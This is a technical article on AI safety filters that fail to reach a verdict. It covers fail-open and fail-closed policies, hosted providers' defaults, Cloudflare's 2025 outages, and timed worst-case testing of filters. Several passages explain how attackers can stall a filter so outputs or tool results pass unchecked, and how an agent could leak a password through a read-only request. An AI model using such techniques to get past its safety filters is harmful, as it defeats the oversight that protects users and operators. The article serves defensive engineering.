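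Operators can also run independent copies of a service for different groups of customers. Cloudflare now does this for some services, and one copy of its program-running service handles only free customers. The company did this mainly to contain faulty updates, but the same separation would keep one group's slow checks out of another group's queue. The drawback is wasted capacity, because idle workers in one group can't help a busy group.

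With a limit of one running check per user, an attacker needs four accounts to occupy four workers. Per-user limits work less well for tool results, because a thousand users' agents may fetch the same hostile web page, and each request then counts against a different, innocent user. The filter can instead store a fingerprint of any text that has exhausted its step budget and return "no verdict" at once when the identical text arrives again. An attacker can get around this by changing one character of the page on every visit, so the operator may also want a limit per website.

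### Failing open or closed

Suppose an operator loses 1 unit from a needless block, mostly through annoyed users, and 1,000 units from a harmful output that gets through. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, the average loss from passing an unchecked output is 0.1 units, so failing open is better than blocking. But some of the outputs that stall a filter come from people who wanted it to stall, so the overall rate of harmful outputs may not apply to them. If one in 100 outputs that stall the filter is harmful, the average loss from passing one is 10 units, and failing closed is better.

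The cause of the missing verdict therefore matters. An operator might fail open (let the text through) when a power failure takes the filter offline, and fail closed (block it) when a particular text has used up its step budget. The operator can't always tell these cases apart, because an attacker who occupies all the workers also causes what looks like an ordinary outage.

Whether to show a chat reply when the filter reaches no verdict depends on what the model could plausibly write. A cookery assistant can reasonably show an unchecked recipe, but a general assistant that might explain how to make a weapon should fail closed and withhold the reply. The user can then ask again or request a shorter answer. If the application streams its replies, it can stop after the last passage that passed the check instead of withdrawing the whole reply.

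A tool result usually deserves less trust, because an outsider may have written it and may benefit if the filter fails open. The application can withhold the result and give the model a short notice that the filter could not check it, so the agent can try another source. This does little harm if the result was one of ten pages from a search, but it can end the task if it was the user's own document. Withholding can also let outsiders disrupt agents, since anyone who can comment on a page could add text that stalls the filter and makes the whole page unavailable.

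Nearly all irreversible actions, such as sending money or deleting a backup, call for failing closed. Delaying a payment by a few minutes usually does less harm than making the wrong one. Sometimes the delay itself does lasting damage, for example when an agent needs to cancel a stolen password before someone uses it. An operator can approve a few such emergency actions in advance and leave the rest blocked.

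In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-second limit on a filter that reasons before deciding. When the filter reached no verdict in time, allowing actions by default let them through unreviewed, while blocking them by default cut the number of completed tasks from 5 to 3 out of 10.

### Options between open and closed

A second check that needs less computation can give a rough verdict when the main one runs out of time, but it must not depend on the component that stalled. For example, a search for a fixed list of words with the Aho–Corasick algorithm takes at most 7.4 million steps on the longest tool result, so it finishes in under a tenth of a second whatever the text contains.

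An attacker who can stall the main filter then faces only the weaker second check. The operator can compensate by making that check much stricter than would be tolerable if it ran on all traffic. If one output in 1,000 times out and the second check wrongly blocks 20 per cent of those, it adds two needless blocks per 10,000 outputs. But even a strict word list misses paraphrases, so it can't replace the main filter where a single harmful output would do serious damage.

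Holding an output for human review works best when there is little to read. If a service produces a million outputs a day and one in 1,000 times out, its reviewers would receive 1,000 cases a day, or about 33 hours of work at two minutes each. Long replies take much longer. At 1,500 characters a minute, one person would need almost six hours to read the longest reply from GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers can judge a proposed payment or a single command much faster, provided the request shows what the action will do. The system also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers, which for most actions should expire.

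Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, falls back on the user in two situations. In its automatic mode, a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions eventually triggers a permission prompt to the user. If automatic mode isn't available when a session starts, for instance because Anthropic has temporarily turned it off, the session starts in manual mode. With these prompts, someone still decides whether an action runs, but a user who sees many of them may start approving without reading.

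The system can also let the agent continue with actions that the operator could undo. Without a verdict, the agent might draft an email or edit a copy of a file, but the application would not let it send or delete anything. If the missing verdict concerned a tool result, the restriction should last for the rest of the session, because an instruction hidden in the result can take effect many steps after the model reads it.

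The default rules of Claude Code's automatic mode show roughly where such a line could run, although Anthropic wrote them for a working classifier. The Decoder reports that the classifier allows file operations in the working directory and web requests that only read data, and blocks mass deletions in cloud storage and software releases to live systems. However, even a read-only request can be irreversible, because an agent can put a password into the address of a page it requests, and nobody can take the password back once the request has gone out. An operator who uses this fallback should therefore also limit which websites the agent can contact.

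### What hosted filters do without a verdict

Several large providers fail open by default, and detecting this may take a careful check. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the Azure OpenAI content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response still has status code 200, the usual code for success, and the field that gives the reason the model stopped writing looks normal. Only an error object in the filter results shows that the filter did not run. Microsoft advises developers to check for this object, and those who want their application to fail closed have to write that check themselves.

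Google's platform for Gemini models behaves similarly when it calls Model Armor. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that the platform skips screening and continues if Model Armor isn't offered in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google warns that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. In blocking mode, though, the platform still reports permission and quota problems, and a request fails if the chosen screening template doesn't exist in the region that handles it. Whether the platform fails open or closed therefore depends on the fault.

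OpenAI's Guardrails library, which adds checks to programs that call a model, has two modes for handling checks that fail to run. By default, according to OpenAI, the library returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, which normally means that the check found no violation, and the program continues. The documentation gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure. A mistyped name would make the check fail on every request, and each request would appear to have passed. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe" and the stricter mode, which raises an exception, "fail-secure". Because "fail-safe" here means that the program continues without the check, operators should rely on the described behaviour rather than the name.

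LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and models, uses the same Google service, Model Armor, with the opposite default. It blocks a request if Model Armor returns an error while scanning an attachment, or if the attachment exceeds the scanning limit of 4,194,304 bytes, according to LiteLLM. It also blocks attachments that consist only of a link, because the linked content never reaches the gateway. An operator can allow those links while still blocking requests when a real error occurs.

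| Service | Fault | Default result | How the application can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | filter down or too slow | output passes | error object in the filter results |
| Gemini platform with Model Armor | filter unreachable or in error | request continues | screening results in the customer's logs, if switched on |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | check fails to run | program continues | stricter mode raises an exception |
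| LiteLLM with Model Armor | error while scanning an attachment | request blocked | error message with the reason |

A provider may understandably choose to fail open, because otherwise an outage in its filter would stop every customer's application at once. But the customer bears the consequences of a harmful output, and only the customer knows whether the model is doing something low-risk, like writing recipes, or something riskier, like issuing refunds.

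### Cloudflare's two outages in 2025

A system can also fail closed by accident. In two large Cloudflare outages in late 2025, errors in security components disrupted ordinary traffic. Neither outage involved an attack and, unlike the company's 2019 outage, neither began with a slow check.

On 18 November, the fault lay in a classifier that scores how likely a request is to come from a bot. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that every few minutes Cloudflare refreshes a file of features, the traits the classifier uses to make its predictions. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The software reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features, far more than the roughly 60 in use, but the new file exceeded that limit. The program had no code to handle the error, so it stopped, and visitors to customers' websites saw error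 pages.

Customers on an older version of the software had no error pages on their sites, but the software gave every request a score of zero. Cloudflare's bot scores start at 1, with low scores indicating a likely bot, and zero means that the software computed no score. Rules that block every score below a certain number also block zero, so websites with such rules turned away large numbers of real people. These rules treated a missing score as a reason to block, which is the opposite of the mistake of treating a timeout as "no match". Handling zero separately would have avoided the problem.

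Prince also describes how the same outage affected other products differently. Cloudflare Access, which checks whether people may enter a company's internal applications, refused most new logins, but nobody reached an application without authentication. This was inconvenient, but it is the right way for an access control to fail. The email filter lost one source of information about senders and caught less spam, but messages kept arriving. After the original fault was gone, a backlog of login attempts and repeated retries overloaded the control panel. The tools that attach diagnostic details to each error also used so much processor time that they slowed the network down. A filter that records every failed check in detail could have the same problem when thousands fail at once.

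Engineers restored most traffic at 14:30, about three hours after it began to fail, by installing an earlier copy of the file. But *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan Cloudflare published a month later, gives the duration as about two hours and ten minutes. Diagnosis was slow partly because the database sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again. For a while, the engineers suspected an attack.

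The outage of 5 December began after Cloudflare raised its inspection limit to protect users of React. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off. According to Cloudflare (2025), they used an emergency switch that had worked before but had never been used on a rule that runs another set of rules. The firewall correctly skipped the rule, then looked for its results, which didn't exist. This caused the older software to return an error page for every affected request. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and hit customers who accounted for 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. The disabled rules only tested future protections, so passing the requests without them would have done no harm.

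In its report on the December outage, Cloudflare promised to replace what it called incorrectly applied "hard-fail" logic. If a configuration file was damaged or too large, the system would log the error and either return to a known good state or let traffic through without scoring it. Some services would let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. In its recovery plan two weeks later, Cloudflare identified two places where the November failure could have been stopped. The code that read the feature file could have fallen back on checked default values, and the main software could have let traffic through when the bot classifier failed.

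Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), which declared the work finished, describes a more selective policy. Services now keep using the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". They fail open or closed only if that isn't possible, and Cloudflare says it chose between the two for each case according to whether reduced service is better than none. The bot classifier would fail open. These are the company's own accounts of its repairs, and how well the repairs work won't be clear until another serious fault occurs.

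Safety filters can adopt part of this policy. If a new deny list fails to load or a new classifier crashes on startup, the filter can keep using the previous version and alert engineers that its protection is out of date. This doesn't help when a particular text stalls the filter, because the filter has no earlier verdict on a text it has never seen. Cloudflare's preference for failing open also reflects its business. Most unscored requests to a website are harmless, and customers pay the company to deliver them. The case of an agent about to delete a database is closer to that of the login service, which was right to keep people out.

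## Timed tests of safety filters on worst-case inputs

A timed test runs the filter on chosen inputs and fails if the filter takes too long. It can find a slow check before release, while a time limit only limits the delay once the filter is in use. The hardest part is choosing the inputs, since a filter can process millions of ordinary texts quickly and still stall on the next one.

### Why ordinary samples miss the fault

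Developers usually test a filter by checking its verdicts on a collection of harmless and harmful texts. Such a collection seldom reveals a slow step, because the text must have the structure that slows the step down and be long enough for the delay to show. In a backtracking matcher, the text usually also has to fail to match. Cloudflare's tests before its 2019 outage contained no such text.

A filter that is very slow on long strings can still run quickly on short ones, even when they have the worst-case structure. The white-space pattern behind the Stack Overflow outage makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 checks on *n* spaces followed by another character. At 100 million checks per second, 200 spaces take 20,100 checks, or 0.2 milliseconds. A string of 512,000 spaces, the length of the longest reply from GPT-6 Astra, takes 131 billion checks, or 22 minutes.

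Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't show how slow a filter can get. One space and one letter are enough to run every line of a trimming function, but the running time depends on how often the lines repeat. A test should report the time for the slowest text, because an average can hide it. If one text in 10,000 takes ten seconds and the others take a millisecond each, the mean is only two milliseconds.

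### Building the test

The developer starts with a list of shapes, each of which strains a different step of the filter.

| Shape | Textbook example | Step it can slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Long run of one character | only spaces, or one letter repeated | trimming, tokenising, searches that restart at every position |
| Near-match that fails at the end | a run of a's followed by b, for a pattern that accepts only a's | backtracking |
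| Many openings without closings | an opening tag, repeated | parsing of web pages and tool calls |
| Deep nesting | opening brackets, then as many closing ones | parsers that call themselves at each level |
| Many matches | telephone numbers from beginning to end | finding and hiding every match |
| Content that expands | a small compressed file of zeros | decompression and everything after it |

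The near-matches must come from the filter's own deny list. For each pattern, the developer takes a text that matches, lengthens every part that the pattern allows to repeat, and changes the end so that the match fails. For the pattern that finds DROP and TABLE separated by white space, the test text could be DROP, then 512,000 spaces, then TABLX. A backtracking matcher reads the spaces once, fails at the X, and backs up through the spaces one at a time. That takes about a million steps, so this pattern passes.

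The test runs each shape at several sizes, starting at 1,000 characters and doubling up to the longest text the filter accepts in production. Ten sizes cover the range from 1,000 to 512,000 characters, and together they contain only about twice as many characters as the largest text alone. The test also needs a few sizes between 10 and 60 characters, because a pattern with exponential matching time can stall on texts that short. Testing only the maximum length would miss stalls on short texts in a filter that rejects long texts before matching them.

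The developer should time the whole filter, from the arrival of the bytes to the verdict, because timing only the pattern matching would miss a slow tokeniser or HTML parser. If the filter checks replies as they arrive, the test should also deliver the same text a few characters at a time, because some parsers and tokenisers start again from the beginning with each piece. If running a large classifier on every test text would take too much compute, the tests that run after each code change can use a stand-in that only records how many tokens it receives, and a nightly test can use the real classifier.

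Each run takes place in a separate process, which the test program kills after, say, 30 seconds. Otherwise one stuck match would stall all the tests behind it.

The test must also check the verdict, because a filter that reads only the first 10,000 characters finishes quickly on any text and would pass any test that measures only time. To catch this, the developer runs each input shape a second time with a forbidden command added at the end and checks that the filter returns "block". For texts over the length limit, the expected result is whatever the operator has chosen for outputs that get no verdict.

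### A fixed threshold and a growth test

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as "no text may take longer than one second". A growth test instead measures how the time changes when the text doubles in length. If *T*(*n*) is the time for *n* characters and it grows in proportion to *nᵏ*, then *T*(2*n*)/*T*(*n*) is 2ᵏ, and the exponent is

*k* = log₂(*T*(2*n*)/*T*(*n*)).

An exponent near 1 means linear growth, and one near 2 means quadratic growth. With exponential growth, the exponent rises with input length. If a matcher makes 2ⁿ attempts on n characters, doubling the input from 20 to 40 characters multiplies the attempts by 2²⁰, which gives an exponent of 20.

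In this invented example, a team tests two filters on runs of spaces no longer than 64,000 characters and requires every check to finish within one second.

| Characters | Filter A | Exponent since previous row | Filter B | Exponent since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5.6 ms | – | 22 ms | – |
| 8,000 | 12.4 ms | 1.15 | 42 ms | 0.93 |
| 16,000 | 35.6 ms | 1.52 | 82 ms | 0.97 |
| 32,000 | 120.4 ms | 1.76 | 162 ms | 0.98 |
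| 64,000 | 443.6 ms | 1.88 | 322 ms | 0.99 |

Both filters pass the fixed threshold, and filter A is faster on inputs of up to 32,000 characters. But only filter B passes a growth test that allows an exponent of at most 1.3 on the last doubling. According to the formulas behind these invented figures, filter A would take about 26 seconds on 512,000 characters, and filter B would take 2.6 seconds. On a tool result of 3.7 million characters, filter A would take 23 minutes and filter B under 20 seconds.

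Filter A's exponent starts near 1 because the timings include fixed overhead and a linear step, which together take longer than the quadratic step on short texts. Filter A would therefore have passed a growth test on 4,000 and 8,000 characters. The exponent measured from the largest pair of sizes is the most reliable.

The team could also have caught filter A with a fixed time threshold at 512,000 characters, and tests should include the production limit wherever possible. Growth tests are useful when the full size takes too long to test routinely or when the limit may rise later, but on their own they miss filters that are linear but too slow. In the earlier example of a pattern with a count of 1,000, a linear-time matcher (exponent 1) needed up to 37 seconds for the longest tool result. Only a fixed threshold catches that, so a filter needs both tests.

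The permitted exponent also depends on the method. A tokeniser that uses a heap takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, so its exponent is about 1.08 at these lengths and it passes. For a classifier that reads the whole text at once, like the one in the earlier comparison, computation rises from 96 trillion to about 2,400 trillion operations between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, an exponent of 1.4. An operator who accepts that growth should test the classifier separately, because a higher limit for the entire filter could allow a quadratic parser to pass.

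### Noise, false failures and counting steps

Automated tests often run on machines that several projects share. Suppose another job slows the last measurement of filter B from 322 to 644 milliseconds. The exponent for the last doubling becomes 1.99, and the test reports quadratic growth even though filter B is linear.

A disturbed measurement has less effect when the comparison covers a wider range of lengths. The text doubles four times between 4,000 and 64,000 characters, so the developer can estimate the exponent by dividing log₂(*T*(64,000)/*T*(4,000)) by four. With the disturbed measurement, filter B's exponent is 1.22, which still passes. Filter A's is 1.58, which is lower than on the last doubling but still clearly fails.

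Repeating each measurement also helps. Interference almost always adds time, so the fastest of five runs is a better estimate than the average. If each run had a 10 per cent chance of interference, independently of the others, all five would be slow only once in 100,000 cases. In practice a busy period can outlast all five runs, so it helps to alternate between short and long texts, which spreads the interference over both. The first run should not count if the language compiles code while the program runs, because that one-time delay makes the short text look slow and lowers the estimated exponent.

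False failures waste time, and a team that sees them every day soon stops investigating failures. If a team tests 12 input shapes on each of 100 code changes a day and one test in 500 fails by accident, it will see two or three false failures daily. Rerunning a failed test up to three times removes most of them, because a real fault produces the same delay every time. Raising the threshold after each false failure also stops them, but eventually the test will pass filters that are too slow.

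Counting steps avoids most of the noise in timed tests. The program can count matching attempts, characters read by a parser, bytes written by a decoder or tokens sent to a classifier, and the counts should be identical on every machine for the same version and input. They can also be used to measure the growth rate on much shorter texts than timing requires. The Stack Overflow pattern makes 500,500 checks on 1,000 spaces and 2,001,000 on 2,000 spaces, so the number of checks grows roughly as the length to the power of 1.999. This measurement takes a few hundredths of a second. The same counter can enforce the step budget in production.

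However, a step count includes only the operations the developer thought to count. For example, a program may add each new character to a string by copying the whole string. If the counter records each addition as one step, the count grows linearly with the string's length while the time grows quadratically. Many regex engines also don't report how many steps they take. A timed test with a generous limit is therefore still necessary.

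### Test suites for pathological inputs

CommonMark is a specification for Markdown, the notation for headings, lists and emphasis that many language models use in their replies. Its C implementation, cmark, has separate tests for pathological inputs. These repeat small fragments tens of thousands of times to produce, for example, unclosed emphasis marks and links, and deeply nested brackets or quotations. Each test has a time limit and also checks the resulting HTML, so a parser can't pass by stopping early.

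CPython, the standard version of Python, has similar tests. Those that Storchaka added for its HTML parser need no precise threshold, because the repaired parser is so much faster than the old one. A test of integer conversion uses a relative limit. Python refuses by default to convert very long strings of digits, because the conversion can take quadratic time. The test permits a long conversion and times it, then forbids it and requires Python to reject the same number in at most half that time. The machine's speed affects both measurements, so it largely cancels out.

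Tests of safety filters can use both ideas. Keeping a list of inputs that once caused trouble prevents old faults from returning, and comparing two runs on the same machine requires less adjustment than setting a limit in seconds. But a Markdown parser's test suite doesn't contain strings that nearly match entries on an operator's deny list, so the operator still has to find those.

### How tools find slow inputs

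Static analysis examines a pattern without running it. The simplest tools look for suspicious notation, such as one repetition inside another, but a tool that checks only for nesting would flag the harmless `^[a-z]+( [a-z]+)* ?$` and miss the quadratic `^a*a*$`. More thorough tools convert the pattern into a state machine and search for a string that can lead from a state back to itself along two different routes. In `^(aa*)*$`, "aa" is such a string, because the second a can either continue a group or start a new one. These tools then repeat the string many times and add an ending that makes the match fail.

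Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically altered texts. To find slow inputs, the fuzzer keeps any text that makes the program do more work than before and alters it again. SlowFuzz does this for programs in general, and found inputs that made the decompression program bzip2 300 times slower. ReScue specialises in regular expressions and uses a genetic algorithm that combines and changes the slowest texts found so far.

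In *Regulator*, McLaughlin, Pagani and colleagues (2022) built a fuzzer into the regex engine used by Node.js. It counts how often each branch of the matching program runs and keeps texts that raise any of these counts, even if the total time hasn't increased yet. Once it has a slow text of up to 200 characters, it repeats each part of that text to find which repetition adds the most work. It measures the work for different numbers of repetitions and fits linear, power and exponential curves to the results. Finally, it confirms that a text of at most a million characters can make the engine run for ten seconds.

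Hybrid tools use static analysis to find a potentially slow input and then run the matcher on it. *ReDoSHunter* (Li, Chen and colleagues) describes a detector that looks for five kinds of vulnerable structure and tests the strings it generates. It can report several faults in one pattern, which matters because fixing only the first may leave the pattern slow. *Exploring Motif-based Heterogeneous Graph Learning for ReDoS Detection* presents a newer method that converts patterns into graphs and trains a model to identify the risky ones. The model's predictions also need timed runs to confirm them.

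### How accurate the tools are

Developers of detectors have reported very different results.

| Detector | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector by Davis and colleagues, 2018 | F1 of 44.94% | ReDoSHunter's developers |
| ReScue | F1 of 3.57% | ReDoSHunter's developers |
| ReDoSHunter | 100% precision and recall | its own developers |
| ReScue | 149 slow patterns found, 4,796 missed | Regulator's developers |
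| Regulator | 4,847 slow patterns found, 99 missed | its own developers |

Bhuiyan and colleagues cite the two F1 scores to show the weakness of earlier methods. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which was the problem. For ReScue, the figures from the Regulator study suggest it was recall. ReScue raised 167 alarms, of which 149 were correct, a precision of 89 per cent, but its recall was only 3 per cent, which gives an F1 of about 6 per cent. Alarms from such a tool deserve attention, but the absence of an alarm is very little evidence of safety.

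The near-perfect scores also warrant caution. In the Regulator study, a slow pattern counted as missed only if at least one of the tools had found it, so the figures leave out patterns that all the tools overlooked. The researchers who built ReDoSHunter and Regulator also chose the conditions of their own comparisons, though they confirmed their findings by running the matcher.

Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), who had built none of the tools they compared, found much less agreement. In *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, they ran five detectors, including ReScue and ReDoSHunter, on about 3,500 patterns from a public website and from software with known flaws. At least one detector flagged 1,411 of the patterns. Of these, 1,051 (74 per cent) were flagged by only one detector, and just five were flagged by all five. Two detectors missed a pattern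 that had already caused an officially recorded flaw. The researchers suspect that many alarms from one static tool were false, but they had no complete list of truly slow patterns, so the disagreement doesn't show which detector was right.

They propose counting a pattern as vulnerable only if certain combinations of tools agree, for example a static and a dynamic one. That reduces false alarms for a company with thousands of patterns to review by hand, but an operator with a few hundred deny-list patterns can check every alarm. At the rate in this comparison, the detectors would flag about 200 of 500 patterns, and a program could run a timed test on each flagged pattern in the engine the filter uses.

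Automatic repair has similar limits. Li, Sun and colleagues report in *RegexScalpel* that, out of 448 vulnerable patterns, their repair tool fixed 348 more than the best earlier method. The maintainers of ten popular projects, including Python, also accepted its repairs to 16 slow patterns. In the tests by Mahassadi and colleagues, RegexScalpel proposed repairs for 401 of the 537 patterns that met the combined criteria, and 364 of the repaired patterns no longer met them. The results were worse for patterns from software whose developers had already fixed a flaw. The tool proposed repairs for all 36 vulnerable patterns in that group, but the detectors still flagged 17 afterwards.

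A repair can also change what a filter blocks. RegexScalpel often limits a repetition to 500 times or adds `^` and `$` around the pattern. If it added those symbols to a deny-list pattern for a database command, the filter would block the command on its own but allow it inside a paragraph. A repaired pattern therefore has to pass the tests of the filter's verdicts as well as the timed tests.

### Incompatible thresholds

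Researchers don't agree on how slow a match must be to count as a vulnerability. In the literature that Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed, some studies use time limits of 1 to 100 seconds. Others count instructions, mostly with limits from 10⁵ to 10¹⁰, although one study uses 10⁴. If an instruction takes as long as one of the steps assumed here, 10⁵ instructions take a millisecond and 10¹⁰ take 100 seconds.

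The same pattern can therefore count as vulnerable in one study and safe in another. A backtracking matcher running `^a*a*$` on *k* a's followed by a b makes (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2 attempts. If each attempt counts as one instruction, the pattern exceeds the limit of 10⁵ at 446 a's but needs more than 141,000 to exceed 10¹⁰. It would count as safe in a study that used the higher limit and texts of 100,000 characters. Counts of vulnerable patterns from different studies are hard to compare, and so are accuracy scores, because whether an alarm is correct depends on the threshold.

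One of the reviewed studies counts a delay as a problem if it exceeds the average response time by three standard deviations, instead of using the same limit for every service. This threshold adapts to the service, but it can allow long delays if response times already vary widely. Bhuiyan and colleagues also found that attackers with modest resources could exploit delays of less than a second.

An operator can instead base the test's time limit on the filter's deadline. If the application waits half a second for a verdict and a check takes twice as long on a busy production server as on the idle test machine, the test should fail at a quarter of a second. The strictest fixed limit in the reviewed studies, one second, is too lenient for such an application.

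### What a passed test leaves open

A passed test shows only that the filter handled the tested texts in time on the tested version of the software. Testing twelve shapes at ten sizes covers only 120 texts, while an attacker can try millions. Research tools make this search easier. *PUFFERDOS* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated search produced texts that caused the same delays as those from an earlier tool but were on average 97 to 3,872 times shorter. A length limit that makes every known bad input harmless may therefore fail to stop a shorter one found later.

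An attacker who knows a filter's patterns can search for slow inputs without sending anything to the filter. Barlas, Du and Davis (2022) demonstrated this in *Exploiting Input Sanitization for Regex Denial of Service*, using ordinary web services that publish the patterns they use to check input. Of 355 such services, 17 published slow patterns. The researchers prepared test inputs on their own machines, probed the services cautiously, and found that six were vulnerable. Many safety filters are open source with public default patterns, which gives an attacker the same advantage. Keeping the patterns secret makes the search harder but doesn't remove the fault, so the operator should run the same search tools first and add every slow text they find to the permanent tests.

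It is uncertain how many attackers do this. The 2024 review identified no publicly described attack, but Mahassadi and colleagues report signs of exploitation for 277 of 286 ReDoS flaws published from 2019 to 2023, using a list compiled largely from security companies' data. However, they describe no individual attack, and none of the flaws they collected is in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Such a high proportion needs to be confirmed with other data before it can overturn the earlier view.

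Unlike any number of passed tests, a proof of a bound covers texts that nobody has tried. If the engine's code follows the proven method, no text can make a linear-time matcher take more than about *n* × *m* steps, however long an attacker searches for one.

But the proof applies only to the matching step and only under its assumptions. Timed tests still catch several faults in a filter with a linear-time matcher:

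- A tokeniser, parser or trimming step takes quadratic time before matching begins.
- The filter searches for every match, so it repeats a linear search many times.
- A large repetition count makes *m* so large that even linear matching takes too long.
- The engine silently uses a backtracking fallback because a pattern contains an unsupported feature or someone has changed a setting.

The last of these can appear after a routine update, even if the filter's own code hasn't changed, so the tests should run whenever the engine, the patterns or another library changes.

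### Measuring the delay to other users

A test that runs one text at a time can't show how a slow check affects other users. A few stuck checks can occupy all of a filter's workers. Barlas and colleagues explain that in services built on Node.js, a single slow match can delay many clients because one event loop handles their requests in turn. So two filters with the same slow pattern can differ greatly in how well they withstand an attack.

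Bhuiyan and colleagues built a load-testing tool that sends a server two streams of requests, one ordinary and one hostile. The ordinary stream starts first and continues throughout, while the hostile stream lasts only a short time. The tool can therefore record how many ordinary requests the server answers, how long they take and how many fail before, during and after the attack.

Their results show that delay alone can be misleading. With the Python package Semgrep, hostile texts of 25 characters raised the average delay for ordinary requests to 1,675 milliseconds, while texts of 1,000 characters gave an average of only 121 milliseconds. But the server recovered at once after the attack with short texts, whereas with the longer ones 73 per cent of ordinary requests timed out and the server didn't recover before the experiment ended. The average for the longer texts was low because it left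 out the requests that the server never answered. A load test of a safety filter should therefore count every missing verdict as a failure and report the number of failures alongside the delays.

The amount of traffic also needs calibration. At 500 requests per second, the researchers' server was already having trouble before the hostile requests began, so the test measured ordinary overload. In another run, hostile texts of 10,000 characters had no effect because the hosting platform rejected such long request headers before they reached the program. That header limit would not protect a filter that receives the same text in the body of a web page. The test has to deliver its texts by the same route that model outputs and tool results take in production.

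For a filter that normally handles 100 outputs per second, an operator could first measure ten minutes of harmless traffic, then add one slow text per second for a minute. The test fails if more than, say, one harmless output in 1,000 gets no verdict within two seconds, or if delays haven't returned to normal a minute after the slow texts stop. During the attack, the operator should also send a few short outputs that the filter would normally block. If any of them gets through, the slow texts have disabled the protection, even if users notice no delay.
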